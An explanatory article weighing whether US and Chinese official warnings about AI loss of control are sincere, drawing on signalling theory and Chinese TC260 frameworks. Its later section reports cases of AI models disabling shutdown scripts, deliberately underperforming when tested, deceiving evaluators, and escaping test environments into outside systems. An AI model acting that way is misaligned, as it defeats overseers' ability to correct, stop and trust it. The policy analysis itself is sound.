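# Sincerity and strategy in US and Chinese official warnings about losing control of AI

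## What have the two governments said about losing control of AI?

Loss of control, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The Chinese word for it is *shikong* (失控). Computer scientists worried about it long before governments did, but since 2023 the United States and China, the two countries that lead the world in AI, have both put their names to warnings about it. Xi Jinping's speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), which China's president gave in Shanghai in July, contains a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Donald Trump was vaguer when he addressed Asia-Pacific leaders that November. AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", he told them, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US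 Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). (Trump's word was "superintelligence", his administration's official term for AI since September 2026. It does not imply a system smarter than people.)

Both governments are also racing to build the technology, which is why people dispute how seriously to take their warnings. In the same remarks, Trump boasted of American leadership and rejected anything that would "control or stifle" AI. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Matt Sheehan judges that China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States as they do about safety.

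### What counts as loss of control

Specialists have no agreed definition of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science published that February, reserves the term for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, systems would need both the abilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way. According to the report, existing systems showed early signs of these abilities at the time, though these were too weak to cause a loss of control, and experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was.

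Other definitions include less severe events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and its loosest usage includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails. An official who warns of "loss of control" may therefore mean a misbehaving product or the end of human authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts more confusion of this kind as more policymakers use the phrase.

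Official texts often mention loss of control alongside misuse, but they are different problems. In misuse, a person wants the harm and the AI system follows instructions. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which both the US and China joined, lists "potential intentional misuse" separately from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Loss of control also differs from an ordinary accident. If a diagnostic tool misreads a scan, the hospital can switch it off and the maker can repair it.

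In Chinese documents, concern about losing control of AI is most easily confused with political control of content. Sheehan explains that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and can cover anything from runaway systems to politically sensitive text. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates parts of a set of requirements for generative AI from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. TC260 wants companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to suspend a user who enters "illegal" or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Only the first demand concerns loss of control, so counting the word "safety" in Chinese policy would not show how much of it does.

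Military promises also need careful reading. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an advocacy group on AI risk, includes the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two years later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. These promises concern decisions that commanders choose to hand over to machines and can usually take back.

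### Three readings of the same words

The *concern reading* of official warnings is that they express a real belief that AI could escape control. The *positioning reading* is that governments issue them to win influence over global rules, allies or markets. The *subordination reading* is that officials may believe the warnings, but put growth or competition first whenever either conflicts with acting on them.

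One speech can support several readings of China's warnings about AI. On 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first formal discussion of AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must prevent the technology "from running away from us like a wild horse" and that humankind needed the ability to press "the pause button at critical moments". Those remarks sound like concern about losing control. According to the UN record of the meeting, Zhang also backed a central role for the UN, demanded more say for developing countries, and accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. Near the end, he promised that China would "continue to prioritize development".

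The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke next. He listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention the possibility of AI escaping control. He also did some positioning of his own, asking every member state to endorse a US declaration on military AI and warning governments against using AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

The three readings can all be true because they answer different questions. The concern reading is about what officials believe, the positioning reading about why they speak, and the subordination reading about what they rank higher. A minister can think that AI might escape control, say so in Shanghai to win over governments in the audience, and still approve a faster build-out at home. So even if Beijing gains from a warning, its officials may believe it. Only the stronger claim that officials talk about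 control purely for influence would rule out concern.

The same event can strengthen both sincere concern and strategic motives. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 speech, a collection of short expert comments, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while those models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, the danger is nearer and China has more to gain from looking like a responsible leader. Lu leaves open whether the change of tone is "strategic or opportunistic".

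A government can also be concerned about losing control of AI and still rank that concern below its other aims. But if it chooses the other aim every time the two conflict, the result for everyone else is the same as if it had not been concerned.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. It acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and commits the parties to more research and more talks. It also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and lets each country's policy differ with national circumstances. It imposes no binding duty, so endorsing it is weak evidence that either the American or the Chinese government was sincere. Sheehan observes that China had plenty of other reasons to attend,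 since its officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, and he could not tell at the time whether Beijing was showing "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

### Whose sincerity is in question?

Strictly speaking, only people can be sincere. A speaker is sincere if he believes what he says, which outsiders can rarely check. Whether an ambassador is sincere hardly matters, because he presumably speaks on instructions.

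In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's top committee, gave one of the most quoted Chinese warnings about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The warning is not in his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), in which he presented AI as an opportunity and regretted the widening gap between rich and poor countries. He gave it afterwards, in reply to the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab (China Daily, 2025). *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025) gives the official account. Ding said that a driver on an expressway does not feel safe pressing the accelerator unless he is sure of the brake. He said disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, but that with strong rules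 under the UN, AI could be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box".

An unscripted answer may reveal more of an official's own thinking than a speech does, though officials can rehearse answers too. Ding's remarks were narrower than the quotations suggest. His rhino was a race between governments, and he did not describe a machine that resists its operators. His brake exists so that the driver can go faster, which fits the subordination and concern readings equally well.

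An agency is sincere if it works on the problem it describes. According to Sheehan, several parts of the Chinese state are competing to lead AI governance. An agency that wants that role has its own motive to stress the danger. Calling a state sincere is a looser shorthand for saying that its policy fits its words, across agencies and over time. In the United States, each administration has to be judged separately, because a new president can replace both the people and the policy, and Biden's beliefs are poor evidence about Trump's.

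Scientists' statements are sometimes grouped with official ones, which makes official warnings harder to count. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking as an invited expert, told the same Security Council meeting that AI carries a risk of human extinction, a much stronger warning than anything Zhang said. MIRI lists him alongside Xi in a memo meant to show China's willingness to cooperate. Wasil and Durgin also combine academics with officials, and they looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that such statements exist in both countries but not how common they are. Sheehan argues that Chinese academics advise their government more closely than American academics do, so their views are evidence of what leaders hear.

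### How much weight each kind of text carries

A decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee outranks almost every other statement of political intent in China. The CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), or Third Plenum decision, sets out reforms across the whole of Chinese policy in sixty items. In item 51, the Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Later items require Party committees at every level to carry out the Central Committee's decisions and make major reforms subject to inspection. Ding said at Davos that the plenum's reforms, more than 300 of them, are due by 2029. To help officials understand and implement the decision, Party publishing houses issued a study guide, which CSIS has partly translated into English as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*.

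The clause's demands are much less clear. China Media Project (2024) noted that the plenum gave few specifics. Sheehan concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause follows food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, and the decision deals with online content elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the Party meant loss of control. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* went further and called for research on the controllability of large models.

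A speech by Xi is not law either, but officials and companies adjust to it. It also matters whom he is addressing. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) that he urged colleagues at a closed Politburo study session in April 2025 to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. Foreigners normally see only summaries like this one of what he tells the Party, but he wrote the Shanghai speech for them as well.

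Laws and regulations bind companies directly. Voluntary standards and ethical norms rank lowest, but their wording can later appear in higher-ranking documents. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to be "always under human control". Sheehan treated that as one ministry's soft law until Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Higher-ranking documents also tend to be less detailed. The Party decision has a single clause on AI safety, while the 2026 version of TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework has passages on deception, disobedience and self-improving models.

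The ranking of official texts is different in the United States. A federal statute binds companies and agencies and stays in force when the president changes. An executive order directs agencies under powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order of October 2023 listed evading human control among the dangerous abilities of powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A strategy paper, such as Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out what the White House wants, but agencies still need legal powers and money to do it. Reports by groups of senators and remarks by a president bind nobody. The US also has no Party apparatus to turn a president's remark into assignments, so it can be forgotten within a week.

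The table lists twelve of the statements in order. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

| Date | Speaker or body | Audience | Statement | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, Chinese ambassador | UN Security Council | AI must not run away "like a wild horse" | None | United Nations |
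| October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | AI should always remain under human control | None | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | Biden, executive order | Federal agencies, AI companies | Evasion of human control is a dangerous ability | Binding until revoked in January 2025 | Text of the order |
| November 2023 | US, China and others, Bletchley Declaration | Governments and AI developers | "Unintended issues of control" may pose substantial risks | None | UK government |
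| May 2024 | Four US senators | Senate committees | Committees should assess the size of AGI risks | None | Wasil and Durgin |
| July 2024 | Party Central Committee, Third Plenum | Party and state bodies | China will set up oversight systems for AI safety | Binds Party bodies; not a law | CPC Central Committee |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Each other, and the public | AI should not control nuclear weapons | None | MIRI |
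| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Davos | AI needs working brakes and UN rules | None | Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai |
| July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | Federal agencies | Government should invest in research on AI control | None by itself | Text of the plan |
| July 2026 | Xi | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Refine measures "to forestall loss of control" | None, but guides officials | Xi |
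| September 2026 | TC260, Framework 3.0 | AI companies and regulators | AI's evolution may exceed human control | Voluntary | MIRI |
| November 2026 | Trump | Asia-Pacific leaders, Shenzhen | AI has "some bad elements"; no "globalist regulation" | None | The Daily Jagran |

Only Biden's order and the plenum decision bound anyone, and neither required an AI company to keep its systems under human control.

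## How can outsiders tell whether a government means its warnings?

Most official warnings about AI, like endorsements of the Bletchley Declaration, require a government to give up little, so it can issue them whether or not it means them. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades, usually in the context of war, how one party can believe another that has a reason to mislead it. Their usual answer is to look for actions that an insincere party would have avoided.

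### What cheap talk can reveal

Cheap talk is a statement that brings the speaker no direct penalty, whether or not it is true, but it can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's word. If the two want slightly different things, the receiver cannot trust an exact report but can learn roughly what is true.

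The following example applies their reasoning to invented numbers. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. An official knows the level and wants his listeners to prepare as if it were 10 points higher. If they believed exact figures, he would add 10 to each one, and they would learn to subtract it. But he can credibly tell them whether the danger is above or below 30. Listeners then prepare for the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the true level is exactly 30, the official wants them to prepare for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He therefore prefers that they prepare for 15 when the level is below 30 and for 65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, listeners could learn nothing about the danger from what he said.

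Statements are more informative when speaker and listener want similar things. Xi presumably shares more aims with the Politburo than with the foreign delegations in Shanghai, which is a reason to give his words to the Party more weight. The same applies to an American president's private instructions to his own agencies.

Some statements are evidence of a government's intentions because making them carries a risk. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat made only in words can reveal a state's intentions when it might damage the whole relationship with the other side. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a model in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that admits to caring more about one issue gives up much of its chance of winning the other, so the admission is believable. If Chinese negotiators told the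 Americans that they wanted a deal on runaway AI more than they wanted better chips, they would weaken their own position on chips, which a warning in a speech does not do.

What officials keep repeating may also help show whether they mean it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could assure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think years of consistent emphasis on the same goals would still be weak evidence.

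### Signals, indices and four kinds of cost

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state can easily send to create an impression. An index is behaviour that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of what the state is, as Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a survey of his work. For AI, a minister's speech would be a signal. Hiring people who can examine a model for deception, and rehearsing for a system that will not shut down, would be closer to indices.

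Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, because a state's actions may reveal its intentions even when they aren't meant as a message to anyone. During the Cold War, the American general Carl Spaatz argued that building shelters for Soviet civilians could be one of the most significant indicators of Moscow's intentions, though the shelters would have been meant to protect those civilians rather than to signal anything to Washington.

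*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands*, so that they are worse off later if they fail to follow through, or they can *sink costs*, paying at the start for something like a troop mobilisation. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

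In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) found two more mechanisms by asking when a state incurs the cost of a signal and whether that cost depends on the state keeping its word. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

- *Tying hands* costs a government something later, and only if it breaks its word. One of CSET's examples is a public commitment to test AI models, which would embarrass a government that then failed to test them.
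- *Sunk costs* are gone from the start, whatever the government does next. Money for testbeds, the facilities in which evaluators try out AI systems, is an example.
- *Installment costs* also fall due whatever happens, but in the future. A scheme to account for the use of AI chips in data centres would need staff and inspections year after year.
- *Reducible costs* come at the start, but a government can earn them back by doing what it said it would. CSET gives the example of investment in more interpretable AI models, meaning models whose workings people can inspect. If the government later supervises AI closely, the investment makes that job cheaper.

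Most real signals combine these kinds of cost. In Quek's example, building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. An AI safety institute would also combine the two. Quek also points out that a state may stop paying its installments, in which case the signal needs something else to back it up. For example, a promise to fund an institute for ten years is only as credible as the constraints that stop the government from cancelling later budgets.

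In December 2017, Quek tested whether observers respond to costs as the theory predicts, using 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat had cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". Each person saw one type of cost at one level, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2.

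The experiment measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what is true. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, yet their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without the signal. Both experiments concerned threats, whereas a state that warns of AI escaping control and presents itself as a careful developer is trying to reassure people. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder. A state that already means to fight loses nothing by committing itself to fight, but most acts of reassurance, such as cutting its own forces, make even an honest state more vulnerable.

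An act is evidence that a government means its warnings to the extent that a government only pretending to be worried would be unwilling to do it. Patell and Guest show why expense alone is not enough. A state that planned to exploit its lead in AI would gain even more than a restrained one from appearing restrained, so it would willingly accept the same sunk costs. Similarly, a government that wanted influence over global AI rules would pay for a conference hall, a permanent secretariat and the delegates' flights, and it might do so even if it had no fear of AI at all.

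### How much should one act change an observer's mind?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, makes the comparison exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(act if sincere) ÷ P(act if insincere)

A government is "sincere" here if it believes AI could escape human control, even if it ranks other things higher. Prior odds are the observer's odds that the government is sincere before learning of the act, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P stands for probability. Even odds equal 1, a 50% chance, and odds of 6 to 1 are about an 86% chance.

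The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the rule works and are not estimates for either country. The observer starts from even odds each time.

| What the observer learns | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Ratio | New belief in sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government gives a speech about loss of control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| It gives no such speech | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
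| It has a binding power to halt the training of a model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| It has no such power | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

In the example, the speech is weak evidence of sincerity because nearly every government would give it. Silence would be more informative. The power to halt training is strong evidence because an insincere government would almost never create it. Its absence proves little, since even a sincere government would fail to create it 70% of the time.

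Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, disputes the idea that states routinely tie their hands. He argues that Cold War leaders kept their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. His evidence is about military commitments, but officials could also fear an AI law that binds them to the wrong rule. If so, a government that refuses to bind itself may be doing what governments normally do, whatever it believes about AI.

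Repeating an easy act adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent speeches would raise belief in a government's sincerity from 50% to 76%, but ten speeches written from the same talking points are barely more evidence than one. Three missing acts, each as informative as the one in the table, would lower belief to 29% if they were independent. They rarely are, because a government that dislikes regulation in general will lack several powers for that reason.

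Two careful observers can agree about an act and still disagree about whether the government is sincere, because they started with different beliefs. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the American or Chinese government is sincere should raise that to only 40% on learning of the power to halt training.

The lack of a rule on some danger is better evidence of a government's intentions in China than in the United States. A Chinese ministry can issue a binding rule without a legislative vote, whereas a US federal statute has to pass both houses of Congress. If China has no rule, its leaders have probably chosen not to have one. If the United States has none, a president who sincerely wanted one might have lost the vote in Congress.

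A harder problem with missing acts is that the 0.3 in the table could be an average of two kinds of sincere government. One puts control first and would create the power half the time. The other believes its warnings but puts growth first, and would create the power only 10% of the time. This second kind would lack the power 90% of the time, compared with 95% for an insincere government. An observer who thought those two equally likely would lower the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 49% on learning that the power did not exist. Missing restraints are therefore good evidence that a government does not put safety first, but they reveal almost nothing about whether officials believe their warnings.

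### What makes an act telling?

A government's act is good evidence that it is concerned about losing control of AI if the act requires a sacrifice from the government, is specific to that danger, constrains the government's own developers, is visible to outsiders and is hard to reverse. Few acts meet all five criteria.

Observers have to consider what a government would itself give up by acting on its warnings. Yoder argues that a rising power has strong reasons to cooperate while it is weak, and may behave differently once it is stronger. Similarly, a country whose companies are behind gives up little by supporting limits on the most advanced AI, because the limits would mainly hold back the leader. The same proposal would be stronger evidence of sincerity from a country whose own companies were about to reach those limits.

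To show that a government means its warnings, an action also has to address AI escaping control. A general duty to report "AI incidents" would mostly turn up faulty products and fraud. The European Union has a narrower reporting duty. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, guidelines under the Act list self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. This shows that EU regulators have at least considered AI acting on its own.

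Outsiders can also look at who bears the burden of a government's AI rules. A government may adopt rules that hurt foreign competitors even if it doesn't fear AI. Limits on what domestic companies may train or release are stronger evidence that it means its warnings, because it loses tax revenue, prestige or military advantage by imposing them.

If officials secretly test a model and make its developer fix it, they may be showing real concern, but outsiders cannot count it as evidence of sincerity. CSET notes the tension between openness and the need for privacy and security. Yet officials who know that foreigners are watching may act to impress them. The most useful evidence is public but dull, such as a job advertisement, a procurement notice or a budget line.

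Finally, an act that a government can easily undo may not last beyond the official who took it, or even beyond his interest in the subject. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for this change in who is in charge and what they want. Biden's short-lived order on AI may have been good evidence of his own concern, but foreign governments could learn little from it about what the United States would do next. Some international commitments are harder to undo, though a commitment is not always evidence of sincere belief. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, separates binding a government from revealing its beliefs, so an institution might bind a member that joined for entirely cynical reasons.

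No list of acts that indicate sincerity stays reliable forever. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a framework for judging claims of good intent in AI, evaluates signals by how easily someone could send them without doing what they stand for, and by how their meaning shifts once people have an incentive to send them. For example, if foreign observers treat a safety institute as proof of seriousness, governments that want to look serious will open one.

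### When an act serves other aims

An act is weaker evidence of sincerity if the government had another reason to take it. Suppose the power to halt training would also let officials block chatbots that criticise them. Sincere and insincere governments would then both be more likely to want it. If the invented probabilities rose from 0.3 to 0.4 for the sincere government and from 0.05 to 0.3 for the insincere one, learning of the power would raise an observer's confidence that the government is sincere from 50% to 57%, instead of to 86%, even if the law's wording were the same.

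Censorship makes the motives behind Chinese rules hard to judge, because a regulator who checks a model before release may be looking for deception or for forbidden political content. Industrial policy can also look like caution, since funding for reliable AI may improve exports and a costly licence may protect a national champion from smaller competitors. Rivalry complicates American policy in particular, because a rule that keeps advanced technology at home may be meant to keep it from China.

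Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns, since the observer knows neither what a state wants on an issue nor how much it cares about that issue compared with others. His example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, command of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry about some of these motives far more than others, so a state seeking to reassure it has a strong reason to claim a harmless one. A government explaining its AI policy has a similar reason to cite concern for human safety, which is among the most flattering motives it could claim.

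The details of a required test sometimes reveal a government's motive. If a pre-release test fails models for political answers but has no questions about deception or self-copying, the government's concern is with content. If the test covers both, as TC260's requirements for generative AI do, observers should weigh the parts separately. A government that exempts its favourite companies or its armed forces from tests for loss of control probably doesn't make preventing that loss its first priority.

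If a government has a second motive for acting, its action is weaker evidence that it means its warnings, but it is not evidence of insincerity. Governments often act only when they have several reasons to, and a minister who fears runaway AI may need the censors' support to get anything done.

### What each reading predicts

The table applies this reasoning to six possible signals. Each column assumes an extreme case: the concern column describes a government that is sincerely worried about losing control of AI and puts preventing it first, and the positioning column describes one that wants only influence. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Open weights are published model parameters that let anyone download, run and modify the model, so its developer cannot withdraw it.

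| Candidate signal | Concern reading | Positioning reading | Subordination reading | Other aims it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budgets | Money for research on control grows with spending on AI | Modest sums, spent where foreigners will notice | Some real research, but an easy target for cuts | Better products; military reliability |
| Institutes with legal powers | Staff can demand access to unreleased models and delay them | An office with an international name and no powers | Capable staff who depend on companies' goodwill | Political control; access to company secrets |
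| Binding pre-release tests | Tests cover deception and resistance to shutdown, and failure blocks release | Principles and voluntary standards for other countries to adopt | Tests that seldom delay a leading developer | Censorship; protection of large firms |
| Incident reporting | Developers must report escapes and near misses, including those inside the laboratory | An international reporting channel with few duties at home | A duty with a narrow definition and light penalties | Cyber defence; surveillance of companies |
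| Limits on own compute | A cap or licence for the largest domestic training runs | Calls for global limits that would bind rivals first | No limits, and public support for more data centres | Saving electricity; favouring state firms |
| Limits on open weights | No publication of models that fail tests of control | Whichever policy wins more foreign users or allies | Publication continues while it helps domestic industry | Keeping technology from rivals |

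The positioning and subordination columns often describe similar behavior at home, but they differ more in what foreigners can see. A government that only wants influence should do most when it has an audience, and should lose interest in safety work that brings no credit abroad. A government that believes the danger is real but puts growth first should still do safety work that requires little sacrifice when nobody is watching, such as funding research on control that delays no product.

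Some rows are better tests than others. A cap on a country's own compute would be strong evidence of concern, because a government seeking only influence or growth would rarely impose one. But the absence of a cap shows little, because a sincere government might also refuse one for fear of falling behind a less careful rival. A safety budget is weaker evidence of concern, because almost any government could afford one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of sincere governments and 60% of insincere ones would fund some research on keeping AI under control. Finding such a budget would raise an outsider's belief that a government is sincere from 50% to only 61%, but finding that a rich government spent nothing would lower it to 11%.

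## What does Beijing mean by "loss of control"?

China's most detailed official account of AI escaping human control comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Every September since 2024, it has issued an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Each edition lists the dangers of AI and the measures that developers, officials and users should take against them. The first edition has one sentence on AI seizing control from people, while the third describes models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

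### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to jobs, fertility and education. It warns that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". For this danger it proposes one technical countermeasure, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields. Such controls would do little about a model that had already copied itself onto somebody else's computers. The first edition suggests that officials knew of the scenario, but it contains little evidence that they had planned for it.

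In Version 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 added that AI could undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" before it began to gather resources and copy itself. The passage is reproduced in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. If that happened, regulators could not wait for early signs before tightening the rules. The committee also added a principle of preventing loss of control that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the committee also wanted agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks.

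The remedies became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights advice that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and a suggestion of "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Both measures are meant to let people cut off a system that starts to misbehave. TC260 also wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might escape control.

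By 2026, TC260 was writing about the present as well as the future. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves more capable and so speed up their own progress. It says people should be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. Among the flaws of current models, TC260 lists taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions.

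A box in the same edition gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. These break-outs resemble the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, though TC260 names no company or country.

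| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI copies itself, seeks power and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI improves itself faster than people can foresee; models deceive evaluators and resist shutdown |
| Timing | Future | Future | Partly present |
| Measures | Emergency controls in sensitive fields | Human final say, circuit breakers, regular tests | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
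| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The frameworks are voluntary, so a developer that ignores the advice on circuit breakers faces no penalty. The official notice for Version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the framework a "technical document" of the committee. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but they expect China to turn its version into technical standards and regulation much faster.

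Their evidence is that TC260 took less than four months after the first edition to draft a list of the standards it would need, and that ten days after the second edition it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. But the early standards to take effect included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which help people to spot fakes and officials to trace them but do not stop a model from copying itself.

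### How the phrase reached Xi

Xi has called for AI to remain under human control since 2023, but he adopted the phrase "loss of control" later. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's collection of expert comments that he warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. She considers the Shanghai speech of 17 July his first known mention of the danger as specific to AI.

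In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He wanted laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology under human control, and in his closing remarks he spoke of preventing a loss of control. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, or mention it in a catch-all phrase with other governance topics. Xi gave safety more prominence in Shanghai, and had said more than usual about it a few days earlier at a national science and technology conference.

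"Inherent" (*neisheng*, 内生) and "secondary" (*yansheng*, 衍生) are TC260's categories. The committee began using "inherent" in 2024 and was using both terms by 2025. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and secondary risks from its wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. In Version 3.0, AI slipping out of human control is a secondary risk, while deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions are inherent ones. Arcesati takes Xi's distinction as one sign that he might be worried about safety flaws in model design. TC260's text is consistent with that reading, but its inherent risks also include biased training data, factual errors and foreign export controls on chips.

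The committee adopted Xi's language after he had used its terms. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. In the preface, the committee promises to look for answers to the four "questions of the times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai, starting with how to get along with thinking machines. These repetitions show that officials follow Xi's language, so they add little to the evidence from Xi himself. The boxed passage on shutdown scripts is more informative, because Xi's speech did not require anyone to collect such examples.

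### What the Chinese words can mean

The word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". It appears in TC260's name, where official translators render it as part of "cybersecurity", and in the title of the committee's framework, where they render it as "safety". Xi also mixed the two subjects in his speech. Immediately after asking for AI to stay under human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology.

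*Kekong* (可控), or "controllable", is just as broad. Arcesati explains that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the cybersecurity sense, a foreign model can be a threat even if it does exactly what its user wants. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The preference for domestic technology has little to do with how AI behaves. Since its first edition, TC260's framework has listed foreign export restrictions as a risk to AI supply chains, and a model that followed every instruction would still be exposed to them if it depended on American chips.

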